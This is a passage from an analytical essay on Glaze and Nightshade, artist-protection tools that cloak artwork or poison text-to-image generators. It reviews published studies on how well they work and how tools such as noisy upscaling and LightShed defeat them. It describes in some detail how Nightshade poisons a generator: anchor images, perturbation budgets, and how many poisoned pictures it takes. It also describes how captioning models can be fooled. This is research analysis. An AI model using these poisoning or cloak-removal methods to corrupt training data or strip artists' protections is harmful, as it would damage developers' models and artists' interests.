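The first row is the most surprising, because the imitator made no attempt to defeat Glaze. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the original Glaze results imply a figure of at most 10 per cent. They think the difference comes from the fine-tuning script. They used a standard public script, while the one Shan's team sent them used an older version of Stable Diffusion than the Glaze paper named and produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. The original experiments may therefore have tested Glaze against a fairly weak imitator, although the artists surveyed had found its imitations of unprotected work convincing.

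Noisy upscaling uses an image model to redraw a picture's fine detail, which replaces much of the perturbation. Averaged over the three tools, it worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) and historical ones (42.2 per cent), which answers the objection about fame. The best-of-four figures are less informative than they look because the imitator gets four attempts and the comparison model only one. An imitator using a single method was still at some disadvantage against Glaze.

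That disadvantage varied widely between artists. After noisy upscaling, people preferred the image quality of imitations made from Glazed art 12 per cent of the time for one contemporary artist and 54 per cent for another. The first artist was also hard to imitate from unprotected work. Artists could not tell beforehand how well Glaze would protect them, a problem that *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) takes up.

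Hönig and colleagues used paid online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to join a study that exposed weaknesses in the tools. They defend this choice by arguing that ordinary people are the potential customers. This seems fair, given that artists in Shan's own survey doubted the public would notice the flaws in an imitation.

They give the same general explanation as for Fawkes, which is that the artist has to act first, and the imitator can choose the model, the training script and the clean-up afterwards. Glaze also has to hide its changes from people, so software that keeps what people see and redraws the rest will tend to remove those changes. This is probably why such ordinary methods worked so well.

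### Is imperfect protection worth having?

Hönig and colleagues showed the Glaze team their results before publication. The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on 2.0, and in June 2024 it released version 2.1 to resist the method. It published sample images to show the improvement, and said that results varied by artist and that art with flat colours and smooth surfaces was the most vulnerable. Hönig and colleagues agree that 2.1 protects against the specific attacks they described, but point out that it doesn't protect pictures artists had already posted.

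The Glaze team also argued that noisy upscaling destroys details of the style along with the cloak, especially in faces and textured work. It first tested its own version of the method and later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better images. Hönig and colleagues had checked for such damage by applying noisy upscaling to unprotected originals by six artists. People preferred the processed picture to the original exactly half the time for quality and 48.3 per cent of the time for style. The damage may matter for some kinds of art, but on average it hardly affected people's preferences.

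The larger disagreement is over whether a tool like Glaze helps artists at all. Hönig and colleagues warn that it can give artists a false sense of security and lead them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze Project takes them to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which people find useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. It says artists understand that the struggle is continuing and will re-cloak their work as needed.

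The comparison with virus scanners is weak, because an update to a scanner protects the whole computer, while an update to Glaze can't protect the copies that an imitator has already saved. But staying offline has drawbacks too. Of the artists in Shan's survey who had cut back their online work or expected to, 55 per cent thought it would significantly affect their careers. For someone who has to post anyway, a cloak that makes imitations somewhat worse requires only some computing time and a slight change to the picture.

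False security seems a more serious problem in how the project describes Glaze. The project clearly warns on its website that Glaze is not a permanent solution and that future methods may expose old work. But on the same page it tells artists that adding noise, compressing or smoothing a picture won't break Glaze, and that "it is not brittle". An artist could easily find this more reassuring than the Zurich results justify.

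### Newer versions and newer generators

The current Windows version is Glaze 2.2, which adds support for newer Nvidia graphics cards. Outside tests have covered only earlier versions. *BridgePure* (2024) tested version 2.1 at its strongest setting, against an imitator who had five or ten of an artist's originals and their cloaked versions and used the pairs to learn how to remove the cloak. An artist who posted the same work before and after cloaking it might accidentally give an imitator such pairs.

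The Glaze Project says its changes are hard to remove partly because they differ between artworks. But *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence of patterns that recur across images, which removal tools such as LightShed can learn. *StyleGuard* (2025) rebuilt Glaze from the published description because the code was unavailable, and found that the imitations mixed the artist's style with the target style. This fits Shan's account of how the cloak works, though the reconstruction may be weaker or stronger than the real program.

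*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) argues that general-purpose image models can now remove such protections. It includes a user study with newer models, FLUX and GPT-4o, but that study tested Mist, not Glaze. Both tools target the part of a generator that turns pictures into features, so Glaze's users have some reason to worry. Shan's team, Hönig and colleagues, and *BridgePure* all relied mainly on 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, so it is unclear how much Glaze hinders someone fine-tuning a current generator.

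## Nightshade: poisoning image generators

While Glaze hampers people who fine-tune a generator on one artist's pictures, Nightshade attacks the generator itself, so that anyone who uses it gets wrong pictures for certain words. Shan, Ding and colleagues described the method in their paper *Nightshade* in October 2023. The app came out in January 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in its first five days.

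The paper reports that about a hundred altered pictures can make a generator draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. This is surprising because large generators learn from hundreds of millions of pictures. Earlier attacks on image classifiers usually had to poison at least 5 or 20 per cent of the training data, depending on the attacker's aim, and one attack on a generator had poisoned half. Even 1 per cent of a large generator's data would be millions of pictures.

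Earlier research suggested that less poisoned data might be enough. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack on a CLIP model using 1,000 altered pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of its dataset. The model mislabelled a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. But that attack only had to change the label for one picture, while Nightshade has to change what a generator draws whenever a particular word appears in a prompt.

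### Why a few pictures can matter

Shan attributes this to what he calls concept sparsity, meaning that very little of the training data relates to any one word. In his dissertation, he counts words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public dataset of about 600 million captioned pictures. "Dragon" appears in 0.049 per cent of them, or about 294,000. Pictures of closely related things also teach a model about dragons, and including them raises the share to 0.104 per cent, or about 624,000 pictures. An attacker who wants to change what a model draws for "dragon" has to outweigh those 624,000 and can ignore the other 599 million. Over 92 per cent of the nouns are rarer than "dragon", each appearing in less than 0.04 per cent of captions.

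A hundred pictures is still very few compared with 624,000. The rest of the explanation is how the team ran its tests. It trained one generator from scratch on only a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 related to each concept the team attacked. The other three generators (Stable Diffusion 2, the newer Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and the team updated them with 100,000 new pictures. If the concepts were as common in the new pictures as in the original data, only about 160 of the new pictures would have related to an average concept. A hundred poisoned pictures are a large addition to 160, although they also had to override what the generator had already learned.

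### From mislabelled cats to altered dogs

The team first tried pairing pictures with the wrong captions, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. It tested this on 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles). In Stable Diffusion XL, the effect was weak with 500 mislabelled pictures. With 1,000 it was obvious, and the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture.

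This method needs a lot of pictures, and a filter that compares captions with pictures caught 89 per cent of them. The method also requires false descriptions in a web page's alternative text. Blind people rely on this text through screen readers. Shan overlooks them when he writes that the false descriptions shouldn't generally affect ordinary users, because browsers show the text only when a picture fails to load.

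Nightshade keeps the captions accurate. To make a generator produce cats when asked for dogs, it starts with real, captioned photos of dogs and ranks them by how closely the caption matches the word "dog". It picks at random from the top 5,000 so that a defender can't repeat the selection. It then prompts an openly available generator for "a photo of a cat" many times to produce images of very typical cats, called anchor images. Finally, it pairs each dog photo with an anchor image and computes a perturbation with Glaze's formula, using the anchor image as the target instead of a restyled copy of the same photo.

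The perturbation budget is 0.07, slightly more than the 0.05 that the team chose for Glaze. Each picture takes about 94 seconds to process on a graphics processor. The altered picture still looks like a dog and has a caption about a dog, but the generator's feature extractor places it near pictures of cats.

The anchor images are important for keeping the number of poisoned pictures low. A version of Glaze that the team adapted for the same purpose needed about 800 pictures. Ordinary training pictures vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas pictures aimed at similar, typical cats all pull the model the same way. For example, if 100 ordinary dog photos each pushed the model by one unit, but in such varied directions that their combined push towards "dog" was only 10 units, then 20 poisoned photos that each pushed one unit towards "cat" would outweigh them.

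### What happened to the generators

The team generated 1,000 pictures for each poisoned concept and used CLIP to check whether they showed the right thing. It also asked 185 people to rate a sample. Unpoisoned generators failed the CLIP check less than 8 per cent of the time. With 50 poisoned pictures the failure rate was 70 to 80 per cent, and with 200 it was above 84 per cent for all four generators. Many of the pictures that passed were still bad, including a dog with six legs. People rated only 40 per cent of them usable after 25 poisoned pictures and 20 per cent after 50.

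Longer prompts did little to weaken the attack. It still worked about 90 per cent of the time when the team asked for a dog in the Amazon rainforest, a blue dog or a dog in the style of Van Gogh. Substituting another word didn't avoid the damage much either, because it spread to related words. In the table, distance is how far apart two words are in the space where the generator represents text, and the percentages are failure rates for Stable Diffusion XL.

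| Distance from the poisoned word | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also damaged images for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". Poisoning "fantasy art" damaged images for "a dragon" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy artist, but not images in Van Gogh's style. When the team poisoned both "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce Impressionism, a request for a dog in fantasy style produced an Impressionist cat.

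Transferability matters for Nightshade too. With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack's success rate was 87 to 96 per cent when the team computed the perturbations on the generator it was attacking, and 72 to 90 per cent when it used a different one. These are good results, though all four generators date from 2023 or earlier.

The number of poisoned pictures needed also grows with the amount of clean data. When the team added clean pictures to the training data of the generator it trained from scratch, a 90 per cent success rate required poisoned pictures equal to about 2 per cent of the clean pictures related to the concept. If that ratio held for a generator trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, corrupting "dragon" would take about 12,500 poisoned pictures. This is a rough guess, because the team tested the ratio only up to 100,000 related pictures. That many poisoned pictures would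 still be a tiny share of the dataset, but many artists would have to target the same word, and preferably use the same wrong concept to replace it.

In one experiment, the team poisoned many concepts at once, with 100 pictures for each. With 250 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion XL got noticeably worse at everything, even at drawing "a person" or "a seashell". FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, worse than the 35.5 of a generator from 2017. With 500 concepts poisoned, it reached 47.4, close to the 49.4 of random noise.

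But poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 pictures. If the team added them to its usual update of 100,000, a fifth of the new data was poisoned, about the share that older attacks on classifiers needed. Similar damage to the generator trained from scratch on a million pictures took 500 poisoned concepts, or roughly 5 per cent of its data. A few pictures can corrupt one word, but ruining a whole generator took many thousands.

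### Filters and LightShed

The team tested several countermeasures against 300 poisoned pictures per concept. One removed pictures that were unusually hard for an unpoisoned generator to learn from. It caught 47 per cent of the poisoned pictures, and 73 per cent of those it flagged were poisoned. The filter that had worked well on mislabelled cats also caught only 47 per cent, and 63 per cent of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. This was presumably because the model it uses to compare pictures with captions relies on different features from those a generator uses. Removing the pictures flagged by either filter reduced the attack's success rate by less than 5 percentage points, because more than enough poisoned pictures remained.

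Looking for sudden jumps in a word's frequency didn't work well, since word frequencies vary a lot between samples. A check for unusual effects on training found less than a third of the poison. The team also replaced all the captions with new ones from BLIP, an image-captioning model, but these usually still contained "dog" or something similar, so the poison survived.

The two filters that caught 47 per cent of poisoned pictures also flagged 10 per cent of clean ones, so they would be even less useful on real data. If one picture in a thousand were poisoned, only about one in 200 of the flagged pictures would be poisoned, and the company would lose a tenth of its clean pictures to remove less than half of the poisoned ones.

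However, none of these filters had been trained on Nightshade's output. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the freely available tools to make their own poisoned pictures, then used these to train a system to recognise the perturbation, reconstruct it and subtract it. LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures with no false alarms, and removed the poison effectively. A single model could also recognise pictures from other protection tools. Researchers had trained a detector for Fawkes in the same way.

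A detector that raised no false alarms in a test could still raise some among billions of pictures, but these results are much better than anything Shan's team found with its own filters. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Foerster said artists "are still at risk" and called for more resilient protection. LightShed's code is available only for research, though a company with good engineers could presumably build something similar.

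The Glaze Project has not publicized a technical fix. In November 2026, the news on the front page of its University of Chicago website, *Glaze and Nightshade*, did not mention LightShed.

### Poisoning the captions instead

Shan and some of the same colleagues have since found another way to poison image generators. Many companies now replace the captions they scrape with more detailed ones from vision-language models, which produce text about a picture. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) perturb a picture of one thing so that the captioning model describes it as another. The company then adds the picture and its wrong caption to its training data.

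This works like the crude cat-and-dog attack, except that the person posting the picture doesn't have to write a false caption. The attack fooled commercial captioning models from Google and Microsoft, whose inner workings the researchers couldn't see, more than 73 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether a Google or Microsoft image generator drew the wrong things. Wu and colleagues found that defences can work but attackers can adapt to them. They expect a "cat-and-mouse game" that makes training data worse and generators more expensive to develop.

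### Poison as a deterrent

Raising costs is also Shan's main reason for releasing Nightshade. He wants companies to have something to lose when they ignore an opt-out, since nobody can reliably check whether they obey. An artist can't know which websites a company will scrape, but if a few poisoned pictures are enough to damage a model, she can post them widely and expect some to end up in the training data. Methods for removing their effect from a finished model are impractical for large generators. The company could search for poison before training, but it would have to check millions or billions of pictures. If it found and removed the poisoned ones, it would no longer be training on her work, which is what she wanted.

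Shan concludes that companies will have more reason to leave protected pictures alone or pay for a licence. He suggests that Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella and work with other owners to poison the concept "mermaid". His team told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing. Such notice is normal in security research, and Nightshade can only deter companies that know about it.

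The argument about throwing pictures out is clever because it means even a good detector helps the artist. But it fails if the company can clean the pictures and train on them anyway, which LightShed appears to make possible. Companies that write new captions already run every picture through a model, so adding a cleaning step may not cost much. I have seen no public estimate of the cost at full scale.

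 Foerster and colleagues' abstract gives none either.

Waiting for a better countermeasure helps a company less than it did with Fawkes. One good countermeasure exposed every photo that Fawkes users had already posted, whereas Nightshade only has to get past the filters in use when a company trains its next model. A new version could therefore work for a while after the old one failed. But the company can keep a copy of the model from before the poisoning, wait for a better filter and train again.

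For the same reason, popular accounts exaggerate when they describe Nightshade's damage as permanent. Shan himself acknowledges that companies can go back, writing that they have "few alternatives beyond regressing to an older model version". That may be their best option, since further training doesn't quickly repair the damage. When the team poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Going back wastes computing time and delays the new model. The loss is minor for a small update but serious for a generator trained from scratch, and it could be enough to deter companies that expect it.

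The poison can also harm people who had permission to use the work. An artist who licenses her work can provide clean originals, but a stranger may have copied the poisoned version to a site whose owner allows training. A university group using a public dataset could pick up poisoned images without having ignored an opt-out. Because the damage spreads to related words, it could also spoil results unrelated to the artist's work. Large companies can best afford to filter and retrain, so the harm may fall mostly on small developers. Shan would accept some of this, since he thinks small companies have the least incentive to respect opt-outs, but Nightshade can't distinguish careless developers from careful ones.

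The benefits to any one artist are also indirect. Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* describes Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who lost would-be clients from her waiting list to AI-generated pictures that often resembled her own. Poisoning her pictures wouldn't bring those clients back. She would gain only if so many other people did the same that companies changed how they collect data.

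Shan's experiments used generators that his team trained or updated itself, and no public evidence shows that Nightshade has damaged a commercial one. 80 Level notes in *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* that only the developers could say for certain. The word "abuse" shows that OpenAI disapproves of the tools, but not that they have harmed it. Scrapers also seem undeterred. Nanda (2026) reports in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that they targeted Cara, a social platform for artists, three times in August 2026 despite its "NoAI" tags. Artists who join such a platform are probably more likely than most people to poison their pictures, so a cautious scraper would have had reason to avoid it.

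Shan borrows the idea of a "tussle space" from David Clark, who argued in 2002 that users, companies and governments will always compete to shape large technical systems like the internet. Clark thought designers should expect this and leave room for each side to push back. Shan argues that the internet's designers did too little of this, which let a few companies take control, and that AI has been concentrated in large companies from the start. He sees Fawkes and Glaze as passive defences and Nightshade as a way for weaker parties to gain some leverage, but he doesn't claim that the tools will settle the conflict.

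On this view, LightShed is just another move in the contest, and Shan has conceded that attackers can get around his tools. In Cheddar's *Artists get creative to protect their work from generative AI*, he compares them to firewalls, much as the Glaze Project compares Glaze to virus scanners. But a company that can clean poisoned pictures cheaply has little reason to negotiate, so Nightshade gives little leverage over it. The comparison with Clark is also slightly strained, because in Shan's own summary, Clark wanted designers to make systems transparent and expose the points of control, while Nightshade depends on companies being unable to tell which pictures are poisoned.
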